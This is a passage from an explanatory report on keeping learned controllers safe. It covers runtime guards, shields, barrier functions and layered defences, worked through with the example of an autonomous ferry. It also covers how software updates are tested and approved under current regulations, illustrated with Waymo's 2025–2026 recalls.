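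The monitor can also hand control back, but *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable first. If the ferry's guard took control at 42 metres and handed it back at 43, control could switch back and forth every second, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this switching can make a system unstable. The usual remedy is to set the two thresholds further apart.

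Nesti and colleagues also protect the monitor and backup from the network's software by running them under a separate operating system with predictable timing, while the network runs under an ordinary one on the same chip. If the network crashes or produces its output too late, the monitor can switch to the backup. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and in both cases the backup handled the learned controller's unsafe behaviour.

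### Shields and barrier functions

A shield checks each command before the machine carries it out. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks the learned component's proposal. If the proposal fails, the shield returns the violated constraints and requests another proposal. If that fails too, the shield uses a backup action.

Bansal and colleagues prove that every command leaving the shield is safe, under three assumptions. The check must never pass an unsafe command. The system must start in a set of states from which the backup can always keep it inside that set. Conditions must stay within the limits for which the engineers showed that the first two assumptions hold. None of these assumptions is about the network, so the proof holds before, during and after training.

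A shield that checks each command can let the ferry get closer to the barge than a monitor that checks only the ferry's state, because the monitor must allow for the worst possible next command. If the ferry can accelerate at 0.4 m/s², half a second later it could be moving at 4.2 m/s and be 2.05 metres closer to the barge, and it would then need 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore take over at about 46 metres, while the shield can wait until 42 metres if the command is "hold speed".

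A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the ferry it can be the margin:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The guard requires that h never shrink faster than a fixed proportion of itself, dh/dt ≥ −k·h. As the margin gets smaller, so does the rate at which the ferry may use it up, and at zero the margin can't shrink at all. If u is the ferry's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

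u ≤ a(k·h/v − 1).

With k = 0.5 per second, the limits at 4 m/s are:

| Distance to barge | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 10 m | 0.05 m/s² |
| 48 m | 8 m | 0 (may hold speed) |
| 44 m | 4 m | −0.1 m/s² (half the backup braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −0.2 m/s² (full backup braking) |

The guarantee rests on the same assumptions as before, but it also needs a small margin because a computer checks at intervals rather than continuously. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which calculate a permitted command at every step in this way, can cause chattering, or rapid switching between commands.

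### Learning behind a guard

In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (2022), Murray, Rødseth and colleagues judged it unrealistic for a safety-certified vehicle to learn in service, because it would be hard to prove that the changed behaviour brought no new risks. A guard partly answers this objection, since the proof no longer has to cover the behaviour that changes.

*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a learning system built on this idea. A "student" network, trained in a simulator, keeps learning on the real machine. Its backup is a "teacher", a simpler controller based on the machine's physics. A coordinator condenses the machine's state into one number, which is 0 at the centre of the safe region and 1 at its boundary. When this number reaches a threshold below 1, the teacher takes over for a set time and steers the machine back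 towards the centre.

Cao and colleagues aim to guarantee safety at every stage of learning, even if the student never learns the task. The guarantee depends on the teacher's physical model being close enough to the real machine. They tested the system on a cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot, where it had advantages over other methods of safe continual learning.

The teacher also corrects the training data. Cao and colleagues replace the student's unsafe action in the stored data with the teacher's, so that the student trains on the correction. Without this step, a component could learn unsafe behavior because of its guard. Suppose the ferry's braking rule learns online and is penalized only for delays and collisions. Because the guard prevents every collision, the rule is not penalized for braking too late and may come to depend on being overridden.

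Safe exploration avoids the need for a rescue by trying only settings whose safety follows from earlier results. Suppose the ferry is learning how late it can apply the main brake and stop at least 3 metres from a moored barge. Braking 25 metres from the barge leaves 18 metres of clearance. The developers assume that braking one metre later reduces the clearance by at most 1.5 metres. Braking at 15 metres is therefore safe to try, because it would leave at least 3 metres. That trial leaves 8 metres, which makes it safe to brake another 3.3 metres later, at 11.7. The steps shrink as the ferry approaches the true limit of 10 metres, and no trial breaks the rule.

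The method depends on the 1.5 and on the earlier results staying valid. If the ferry made its first trials empty and then took on twelve passengers, it would need more room to stop, and the next trial could end too close to the barge. The method may also never find a better way of braking if that requires first trying settings it cannot show to be safe.

### Unfamiliar inputs and conditions

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's inputs resemble its training data. A joint report by Europe's aviation safety agency and the company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls this check a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data.

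Many such detectors compare the numbers inside the network while it processes a new image with those for known objects, and raise an alarm if the difference is large. The National Academies explain that this can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. If it can tell kayaks from motorboats by length alone, it may represent a short pedal boat exactly as it does a kayak, and the detector will not raise an alarm. Retraining changes these numbers, so developers must recalibrate the detector for each new version.

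Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, it would flag 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be true. At ten frames a second, the shore operator would get a false alarm about every ten seconds and would soon stop checking them.

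Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, the rate of false alarms would drop to one in a million, and the detector would still catch 97 per cent of unfamiliar objects that stay in view for three frames. But a glint that confuses the detector in one frame will probably still be there in the next, so the developers have to measure the real gain on recorded crossings.

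A mild response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. If the ferry halves its speed to 2 m/s, the distance it needs to stop gently falls from 40 metres to 10. Slowing down for one alarm an hour would hardly matter, but with an alarm every ten seconds the ferry would always be slow.

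Departures from the operational design domain are sometimes easier to detect. The ferry can use a wind gauge, a clock and satellite positioning to check whether it is in the permitted wind, in daylight and on the right canal. Recognising fog may need a camera and a learned component, and the National Academies warn that such a detector will make errors too. Pedal boats would not trigger any of these checks, because they are new objects in permitted conditions.

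Murray and colleagues want a ship to hand control to a human operator when the risk or the network's uncertainty is too high, or else go to a state of minimum risk. The warning must come early, since the operator may not be watching closely. If the ferry's operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the ferry travels 40 metres in that time, almost half the width of the canal. It should therefore start slowing down as soon as it alerts the operator.

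### Online risk models for ships

Guards based on distance don't account for how likely an accident is or how much harm it would do. An online risk model estimates both while the ship is under way. Ingrid Bouwer Utne, who co-wrote several of the studies, points out in Norwegian SciTech News' *Autonomous vessels need to be more afraid of dying* that developers often use the distance between vessels as a risk factor, although ships also run aground, catch fire and capsize.

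Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) turn the results of an STPA into a Bayesian network in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*. For the ferry, "the braking rule brakes too late" could be one node, with arrows leading to it from poor light, heavy traffic and a slow camera system. Instruments and an electronic chart supply the current conditions, the network updates the risk, and a supervisory controller uses the updated risk to make decisions. In an earlier version, described in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022), the controller chose the engine system, the control mode and the speed, weighing risk against operating cost.

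Johansen and colleagues compared their controller with data from a crewed ship on two coastal routes and found that it chose similar speeds and manoeuvres. This is good evidence that the controller behaves sensibly on ordinary voyages, but weaker evidence about emergencies, which may not have occurred on those two routes.

Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, use such a model to choose a ship's path. For each point on a possible path, the model gives the probabilities of five levels of severity for a collision and for a grounding. The levels have weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, where 256 stands for loss of life, loss of the ship or a large oil spill. The index for each type of accident is the average weight divided by 256, and the two combine as

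r = 1 − (1 − r_collision)(1 − r_grounding).

The planner rejects any stretch of path on which r exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a short dangerous one. Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent probability of the worst kind of collision and 20 per cent of the second worst. The collision index is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is right at the limit. A grounding index of 0.02 would raise r to 0.167, and the planner would search for another path.

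Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the model to accident data, so its values only rank one place against another, and the limit does not literally tolerate a one-in-ten chance of disaster. They tested the model in a simulated entry to Kristiansund harbour, assuming that other ships held their course and speed. The model covers only the accidents its makers put into it, so if the hazard analysis for the ferry left out swimmers, the risk index would stay low even with a swimmer in front of the bow.

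### Defence in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 proposal combines several guards, modelled on those of a nuclear power station. In such a station, an ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant approaches its limits, and a simple shutdown system stops it if both fail. Safety depends on the shutdown system, so engineers verify it most thoroughly. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, and the limitation system makes them rarer.

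On the ferry, the camera system and the learned braking rule would form the first layer. A second learned system, with its own cameras, would detect obstacles without identifying them. The third layer would be a laser scanner and the backup brake, with no learned components. If the first layer failed to brake for one kayak in 1,000, and the second caught nine out of ten of these failures, the third layer would have to brake about once every 500 days at 20 kayaks a day. Without the second layer, it would have to brake about once every 50 days.

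The figure of nine out of ten is a guess, because both learned systems may fail on a kayak in glare. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, since they rely on the second layer only to make abrupt interventions rare enough for people to tolerate, not to make the ferry safe. An error in the estimate would therefore affect comfort more than safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to develop the layers together so that they suit each other. In one of their examples, a self-driving car's main system correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency backup detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They also suggest several backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on a highway. A verified detector would choose between them.

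Guards can also show that a learned component is getting worse. For a car, the critical claim might be that it never hits a pedestrian, and a lesser claim might be that it always stays at least a metre away from pedestrians. Violations of the lesser claim are safety performance indicators, which are early signs of trouble. The ferry could record how often its margin falls below 5 metres. If this happened twice in May and thirty times in June, the developers would know that the braking rule had drifted, even though nobody had been hurt.

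*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) links such guards to the tests and proofs done before release. The monitor uses known failures and thresholds from the tests and must enforce the properties from the proofs.

### When the guard relies on learned perception

All this is little use if the barge is missing from the guard's data. If the stopping-distance guard gets its distance from the camera system, and the camera system misses the barge, the guard will correctly calculate that the ferry can stop before the far quay. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published guards for self-driving cars, which check the car's actions against the same representation of the road that the car uses.

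Adding sensors is not enough, as the 2018 self-driving car crash in Tempe showed. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. As it approached the pedestrian, its software repeatedly reclassified her, from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and never correctly predicted her path.

One reply is to give the guard separate perception simple enough to verify. Bansal and colleagues use a lidar program that looks only for the presence of an obstacle. Geometry guarantees that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

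y ≥ k·x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres for the ferry. A kayaker who rises 0.8 metres above the water is then certain to be detected within 70 metres, but a swimmer's head, at 0.25 metres, only within 15. To stop gently in 15 metres, the ferry must go no faster than √(2 × 0.2 × 15), or about 2.4 m/s. The guarantee for swimmers therefore costs the ferry 40 per cent of its speed.

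Bansal and colleagues tested the approach in a driving simulator with a learned driver called TransFuser++. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| Guard | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
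| Lidar | 0 | 1 |
| Lidar and the network's lane detection | 0 | 7 |

The guards prevented every collision. But with lidar alone, the guard also stopped the car for obstacles beside the lane, and the car finished only one route in ten. When the guard could also use the network's estimate of the lane markings, the car finished seven in ten, because the guard could ease off the throttle instead of braking.

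This brings some learned perception back into the guard. If the network missed an obstacle and also misplaced the lane, the improved guard might only ease off where the plain one would have braked. Bansal and colleagues reply that either guard's guarantee covers only missed obstacles, and that the lane detector must not depend on the obstacle detector or feed into it. They acknowledge trading a little robustness for better performance. They also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, leaving crossing traffic as an open problem.

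Another approach is to simplify the system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a driverless shuttle on a fenced track doesn't need sophisticated perception. Similarly, a drone that is safe anywhere inside a block of airspace needs only a navigation system to check its position. The harbour authority could close the canal to kayaks during crossings, but that would remove much of the reason for an intelligent ferry.

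### When stopping is not safe

Most of these backups end by stopping the machine, which is not always safe. Braking does not protect a car about to be hit from the side, and San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The ferry's guard could likewise stop the ferry in front of a cargo boat.

The shield's second assumption, that every state in the safe set has a safe action, suggests a partial answer. A position where both stopping and continuing are dangerous does not belong in the set, so the guard has to act before the ferry gets there. The crossing takes about a minute, and a cargo boat at 3 m/s covers 180 metres in that time, so the guard should keep the ferry at the quay whenever a cargo boat is within 180 metres of its path. Many larger vessels broadcast their positions by radio, so this check may not need a camera.

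Kayaks don't broadcast anything, and they can turn up after departure. The developers could assume the worst case, that any kayak may head for the ferry at 1.5 m/s at any moment. With the gentle brake, the guard would then have to keep kayaks 70 metres away on a canal 100 metres wide, and the ferry would hardly ever leave on a summer afternoon. With the main brake, the distance falls to about 12 metres, or 15 with the half-second response time, but each intervention could throw standing passengers to the deck. The mathematics of guards can be used to enforce either choice, but not to determine how many falls on deck are acceptable to prevent one collision.

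## How updates are checked and approved: processes, standards and law

A guard limits the harm a bad update can do, but somebody still has to decide whether to install each update. The verification group at the 2019 workshop in Trondheim proposed a three-step process for this. As Ramos and colleagues describe it, developers define the behaviour they want, test whether the system behaves that way, and then monitor it for as long as it is in use for any change that calls for new tests.

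### Desired behaviour, tests and assumptions

In the first step, developers describe how the whole system should behave, and work out requirements for its parts only as far as necessary. Much of this comes from the hazard analysis. For the ferry, the description would include braking fully before an approaching kayak comes within 15 metres.

Behaviour that people judge by experience is harder to describe. Thieme and colleagues mention a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It contains a model of a competent and careful driver, which developers can compare with their car. But drivers differ by age, experience and country. A model of people who follow set procedures, such as the operators of a nuclear power station, would be easier to write.

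A system can also detect a hazard and respond badly. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a response to water that the car had already detected, so better sensors alone would not have helped. Companies write these reports themselves for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety agency.

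In the second step, developers test the system against criteria set beforehand. Ramos and colleagues want the tests to reduce two kinds of uncertainty. The first is whether a given behaviour counts as desired. If the ferry stops three metres from a kayak that was already drifting away, the testers have to decide whether that was a success or a near miss. The second is whether a result in one situation also holds in similar ones. Tests therefore have to cover many types of situation and repeat each many times. Tests that don't involve an operator can run in a simulator faster than real time. Handing control to the shore operator is harder to verify, partly because a test with a real person can't be sped up.

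Developers also record what they assumed about the system and its surroundings, because a test result is valid only while its assumptions hold. In the third step, they monitor those assumptions. Part of the ferry's list might look like this:

| Assumption | What depends on it | How to monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching craft move at up to 1.5 m/s | The 15-metre braking limit | Record speeds with the laser scanner |
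| The main brake stops the ferry within 7 metres from 4 m/s | The same limit | Test it every week with a full load |
| Five in 100,000 encounters are with kayaks crossing at dusk | The estimated miss rate | Count them every month |
| The cameras point the way they did in training | Every camera test | Compare the position of landmarks on the quay |
| The operator understands an alert within ten seconds | When the ferry starts to slow down | Log the response times |

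The scanner would reveal the arrival of electric boards, even though nobody had thought of them, because the first assumption is about speed rather than kayaks. Checking the listed assumptions would not reveal a child on an inflatable toy, who is slow and breaks none of them.

Participants at the workshop saw two other uses for monitoring. Continuous performance records could replace periodic inspections, and an authority could withdraw the operating licence if performance became inadequate. A system could also simulate variations of its current situation a short time ahead to check that it would respond safely.

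### Working out what to test again

Change analysis traces the effects of a change to every claim that depends on the changed part. For the ferry, four changes would have quite different consequences.

| Change | Renew | Probably still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pads of another make | Stopping distance, braking limit | Camera tests |
| Retrained camera network | Miss rate, distance at which it reports a kayak | Stopping distance, proofs about the braking rule |
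| Cruising speed of 5 m/s | Stopping distance, braking limit, the camera system's deadline for reporting | Camera tests, if motion does not blur the images |
| Move to another canal | Camera tests, traffic counts, assumed speeds | Stopping distance |

Updates are hard to check because a change in one component can alter what an unchanged component does. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an example from Waymo, whose cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the unchanged feature sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

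An analyst who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed this. To find it, the analyst would have had to list every feature that uses the predictions and test each one in the situations where it acts, including stops for school buses. Almost everything in a driving system depends on predictions, so this comes close to testing the whole car again.

Waymo instead found the problem through field monitoring, which identified an incident on 22 September that turned out to be the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

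According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether a software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. These later violations may have had other causes, since the recall described one specific fault. Even so, developers who correct one cause of a hazard still have to check whether the hazard remains.

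### From a single pass to a repeating cycle

Car makers follow the V-model, a development process that runs once and ends at release. Ramos and colleagues conclude that it may no longer be adequate and that developers should replace it or adapt it into something like DevOps (development and operations), in which the people who write the software and the people who run it share one repeating cycle.

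On the ferry, records of the summer's crossings would lead to new requirements and new training images for the next version. Each cycle still contains a V, but adds automatic tests and a path from operation back to the requirements. The tests are automatic because a team that needs six months to test by hand can't repeat the cycle often.

DevOps developed around websites, where a company can replace a faulty release with the old version within minutes. The ferry's developers can also restore an old version, but that can't undo a collision, so their cycle needs a point at which somebody can refuse a release.

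The safety case has to go through the same cycle. One practical way is to label each piece of evidence with the software version and conditions it came from. Suppose the claim that the camera system misses at most one kayak in 1,000 rests on 3,000 encounters with version 6. For version 7, the developers can repeat the encounters, or replay the recorded images and show that both versions give the same reports. Or they can make a weaker claim and compensate for it, for instance by lowering the ferry's speed.

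Evidence from service can also undermine a claim when nothing has changed. If the camera system misses three kayaks in its first 500 encounters, the claimed miss rate of one in 1,000 is doubtful. At the claimed rate, three or more misses would occur in only about one of every 70 such trials. The reviewer should ask for a higher estimate and trace which other claims depended on the old one.

Under UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, developers should revise the safety case when the product or its surroundings change, and track safety performance indicators that show whether the safety case's claims hold in service. Revision can become a clerical exercise, though, in which people replace "version 6" with "version 7" throughout and leave the argument as it was. Thieme and colleagues report a remark from an earlier workshop that technical specialists are optimistic by nature, which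 is a good reason to have someone outside the team review the changes.

### Trial running in the background

Before the ferry relies on a new camera network, developers can run the network in the background, which is often called shadow mode. The new network receives the same live images as the approved one, but its reports go only to a log. People then examine the cases where the two networks disagree.

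The new network's miss rate is at most the old network's miss rate plus the share of kayaks that only the old network finds. The comparison of simulated and real kayaks added two rates in the same way. If the new network misses no kayak that the old one finds in 3,000 encounters, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 1,000 for that share. If the old network misses one kayak in 1,000, the new one would then miss at most about two in 1,000.

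This takes as long as an ordinary test, 150 days for one ferry, but no passenger depends on the new network in the meantime, and people have to review only the cases where the two networks disagree. A hundred ferries on similar canals would collect the 3,000 encounters in a day and a half. Kayaks that both networks miss are not logged unless another sensor detects them.

Replaying a recording allows the same comparison, but running the new version in the background tests it in today's conditions, including the pedal boats that arrived in June. Neither method shows how kayakers would have reacted if the new version had been in control. To learn that, developers need a staged release, in which a few vehicles get the update first.

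A staged release is good at catching common problems but bad at catching rare ones. Waymo's August release reached most of its cars in mid-September, nearly a month after its date, and the first known school-bus incident came about a week later. A few cars may drive for weeks without meeting a stopped school bus in the circumstances that trigger the fault.

### What the rules allow

Regulators disagree about whether an approval can cover versions that don't exist yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. The plan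 may also cover changes the software makes automatically.

For the ferry, such a plan might allow the developers to retrain the camera system every winter on new images from the same canal. The new version would have to find at least as many kayaks as the old one in a set of test images that the developers never use for training. If it failed, they would have to keep the old version. Operation at night would need a separate approval.

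This makes approval less work, but the approval is only as reliable as the tests in the plan. The driving planner that got worse on the one group of scenes left out of its training would have passed if the plan had tested only the other seven groups. Reviewers should therefore spend as much effort choosing the test set as they would have spent examining the first few updates.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The Act also requires providers to limit the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence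 its later inputs, the kind of loop that could teach the ferry to overlook kayaks.

Developers can easily determine changes in advance if the ferry may learn only one number, between 0.05 and 0.10. For a camera network, they can fix the training procedure and a minimum score, but they can't specify which images the next version will get wrong. Whether opaque systems can benefit from this exception will depend largely on how much detail an assessor demands.

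The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Even then, cars, aircraft and marine equipment will mostly stay under their own laws, which the EU has to adapt separately.

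European aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published machine learning guidance that covers only models frozen before approval. A company can retrain its model and apply for approval of the new version, but the guidance offers no way to approve a model that learns in flight.

UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies, requires car manufacturers to have a controlled process for software updates. They must check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, apply to extend the approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of getting such approval, and must recall them if they find a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars.

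Voluntary standards give more technical detail. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including safety measures after release. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions more generally. It sorts AI technology into three classes: what existing safety standards can cover, what they can cover with additional methods, and what they can't cover even with those methods. The report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC have been developing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

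The ferry comes under maritime rules. At the Trondheim workshop, Nils Haktor Bua of the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the Authority assesses autonomous ships under the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) general guidelines for alternative designs. The project has to show that its design is at least as safe as a conventional one. The ferry's developers would presumably have to show this again after any update that affects the comparison. The IMO has also been preparing a code for autonomous ships.

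| Rule or standard | Status | Treatment of updates and learning |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Law since 2022, final guidance since December 2024 | Allows changes agreed in advance, including automatic ones |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and exempts learning determined in advance |
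| EASA guidance on machine learning | Second issue published in March 2024, formal rules proposed in November 2025 | Guidance covers frozen models only |
| UN Regulation 156 | Applies to all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Requires a check of each update's effect on the approval |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published in December 2024 | Covers safety measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary, third edition published in 2023 | Requires upkeep of the safety case |
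| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report without requirements, published in January 2024 | Classifies AI technology by how far safety standards can cover it |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary version scheduled for adoption in May 2026, mandatory version due to take effect in 2032 | Until the mandatory code applies, national authorities judge each design |

None of these gives an opaque network general permission to learn in service where it could cause a hazard. The FDA and the AI Act come closest, but both require the company to define the permitted changes in advance.

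### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how the three steps work for a large fleet under American rules. In April, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers these incidents, others in May, and the correction in June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report a later recall filing's account of the autumn.

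| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, after which Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
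| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The car was clearly supposed to stay out of a closed lane. But Waymo found that in May the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them a higher priority, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

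Whatever tests Waymo ran in June, before release, did not reveal that these measures were insufficient, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. Testing for this is hard because closures vary. Crews use different signs and cone spacings, and a car may approach a closure while avoiding a truck.

Monitoring in service worked better. Waymo's safety committee met the day after the May incidents and restricted freeway driving. None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, so they would not have appeared in Waymo's crash statistics, but the company counted them through its monitoring.

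Waymo was slower to respond in the autumn. In April and May it had restricted freeway driving after six or seven incidents. In October and November there were eight incidents before the software update and three after it, and California acted first. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the problem had returned despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

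People outside the company also supplied evidence. A driver on the same freeway filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV gave this as another reason for its order.

The DMV told reporters that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, the day before the November update, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The recall filing lists three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. If these were separate incidents, three cars entered closed lanes after the update. If they were the same incident and the DMV's date is right, it happened before the update and is no evidence against it.

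California's order covered only California, but Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. Its cars had been using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause was sensible because the same software drove the cars in all five areas.

Each of the two recalls of 19 November covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished installing the correction on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

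The other recall concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo still had no fix on 30 November. In the meantime, the company kept its cars off freeways, narrowing the operational design domain so that the system no longer encountered the hazard. This restriction took effect at once and didn't require anyone to understand the network.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timetable, and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Those tests could provide the evidence Waymo needs. If the DMV wanted to be 95 per cent confident that the cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closures they encounter, it would need about 30,000 varied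 encounters in which no specialist had to intervene, by the rule of three.

### Expense and expertise

Repeated approval costs much more per vehicle for a small operator than for a large one. Waymo can spread the cost of one review over 4,488 cars, and its fleet can collect in hours the experience that takes a single ferry months. If each new version of the ferry's camera system requires 3,000 new encounters, its developers can release at most two versions a year.

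Expensive reviews also encourage developers to save up changes and release them together. This makes change analysis harder, because an unexpected result could come from any of the changes or from a combination. Waymo, for example, released its correction for school buses together with other improvements to how its cars behave around them, which makes it harder to tell which change caused any later difference in behaviour.

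A regulator depends heavily on the company for evidence and needs expertise to judge it. In its recall filings, Waymo decided which vehicles were affected, using information it held as their owner. Its description of the May incidents leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave it too little priority, or both. A regulator can hardly judge whether a correction addresses the cause if the company has not separated the possible causes.

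California's DMV avoided this problem by judging behaviour. Its officials could see cars driving into closed lanes, even after a correction, without knowing anything about the weights. Ramos and colleagues likewise regard behaviour as the main route to certification. But a regulator that relies on behaviour in service has to wait for incidents. To stop a bad update before release, it needs people who can tell whether the proposed tests are hard enough, and developers who explain how uncertain their results are. Agreeing plans in advance lets a few experts examine one plan thoroughly instead of glancing at every release.

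### When waiting is dangerous

An approval process that slows updates delays good ones as well as bad ones. On 30 October 2025 Waymo decided to correct the school-bus fault outside its normal release schedule, and began installing the correction six days later. If the correction had first needed a 60-day outside review, the faulty software could have stayed in service until the end of December.

Whether to wait for a review depends on how likely the update is to do harm. Suppose the ferry's present camera system misses one kayak in 1,000, and a new version should miss one in 2,000. There is a 10 per cent chance that retraining has introduced a serious fault that makes the new version miss one in 200. A review will find any such fault, but it takes 60 days, during which the ferry meets 1,200 kayaks.

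If the ferry keeps the old version during the review, it can expect 1.2 misses. If it installs the new version at once, it can expect

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.14 misses.

The two choices are almost equally good. Waiting would be better than installing at once only if the chance of a serious fault were above about 11 per cent. Neither the developers nor the regulator can estimate this chance accurately enough to rely on such a narrow difference.

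A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, increases the pressure on manufacturers not to delay updates. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by the lack of a software update needed for safety. Courts can also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer could therefore face claims for a harmful update as well as for a missing one.

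Restricting operation is often better than either choice. If the ferry ran at 2 m/s during the review, it would have more time to stop after a late detection, and the shore operator would have more time to step in. If that made three quarters of the misses harmless, the old version would have only 0.3 dangerous misses in the 60 days, a far larger improvement than the new version offers. Waymo's freeway pause was a similar restriction. Regulators could make it a general condition that operators restrict operation as soon as a hazard is known, and may lift the restriction once the correction has passed its review. The ferry's crossings would be slower until then.
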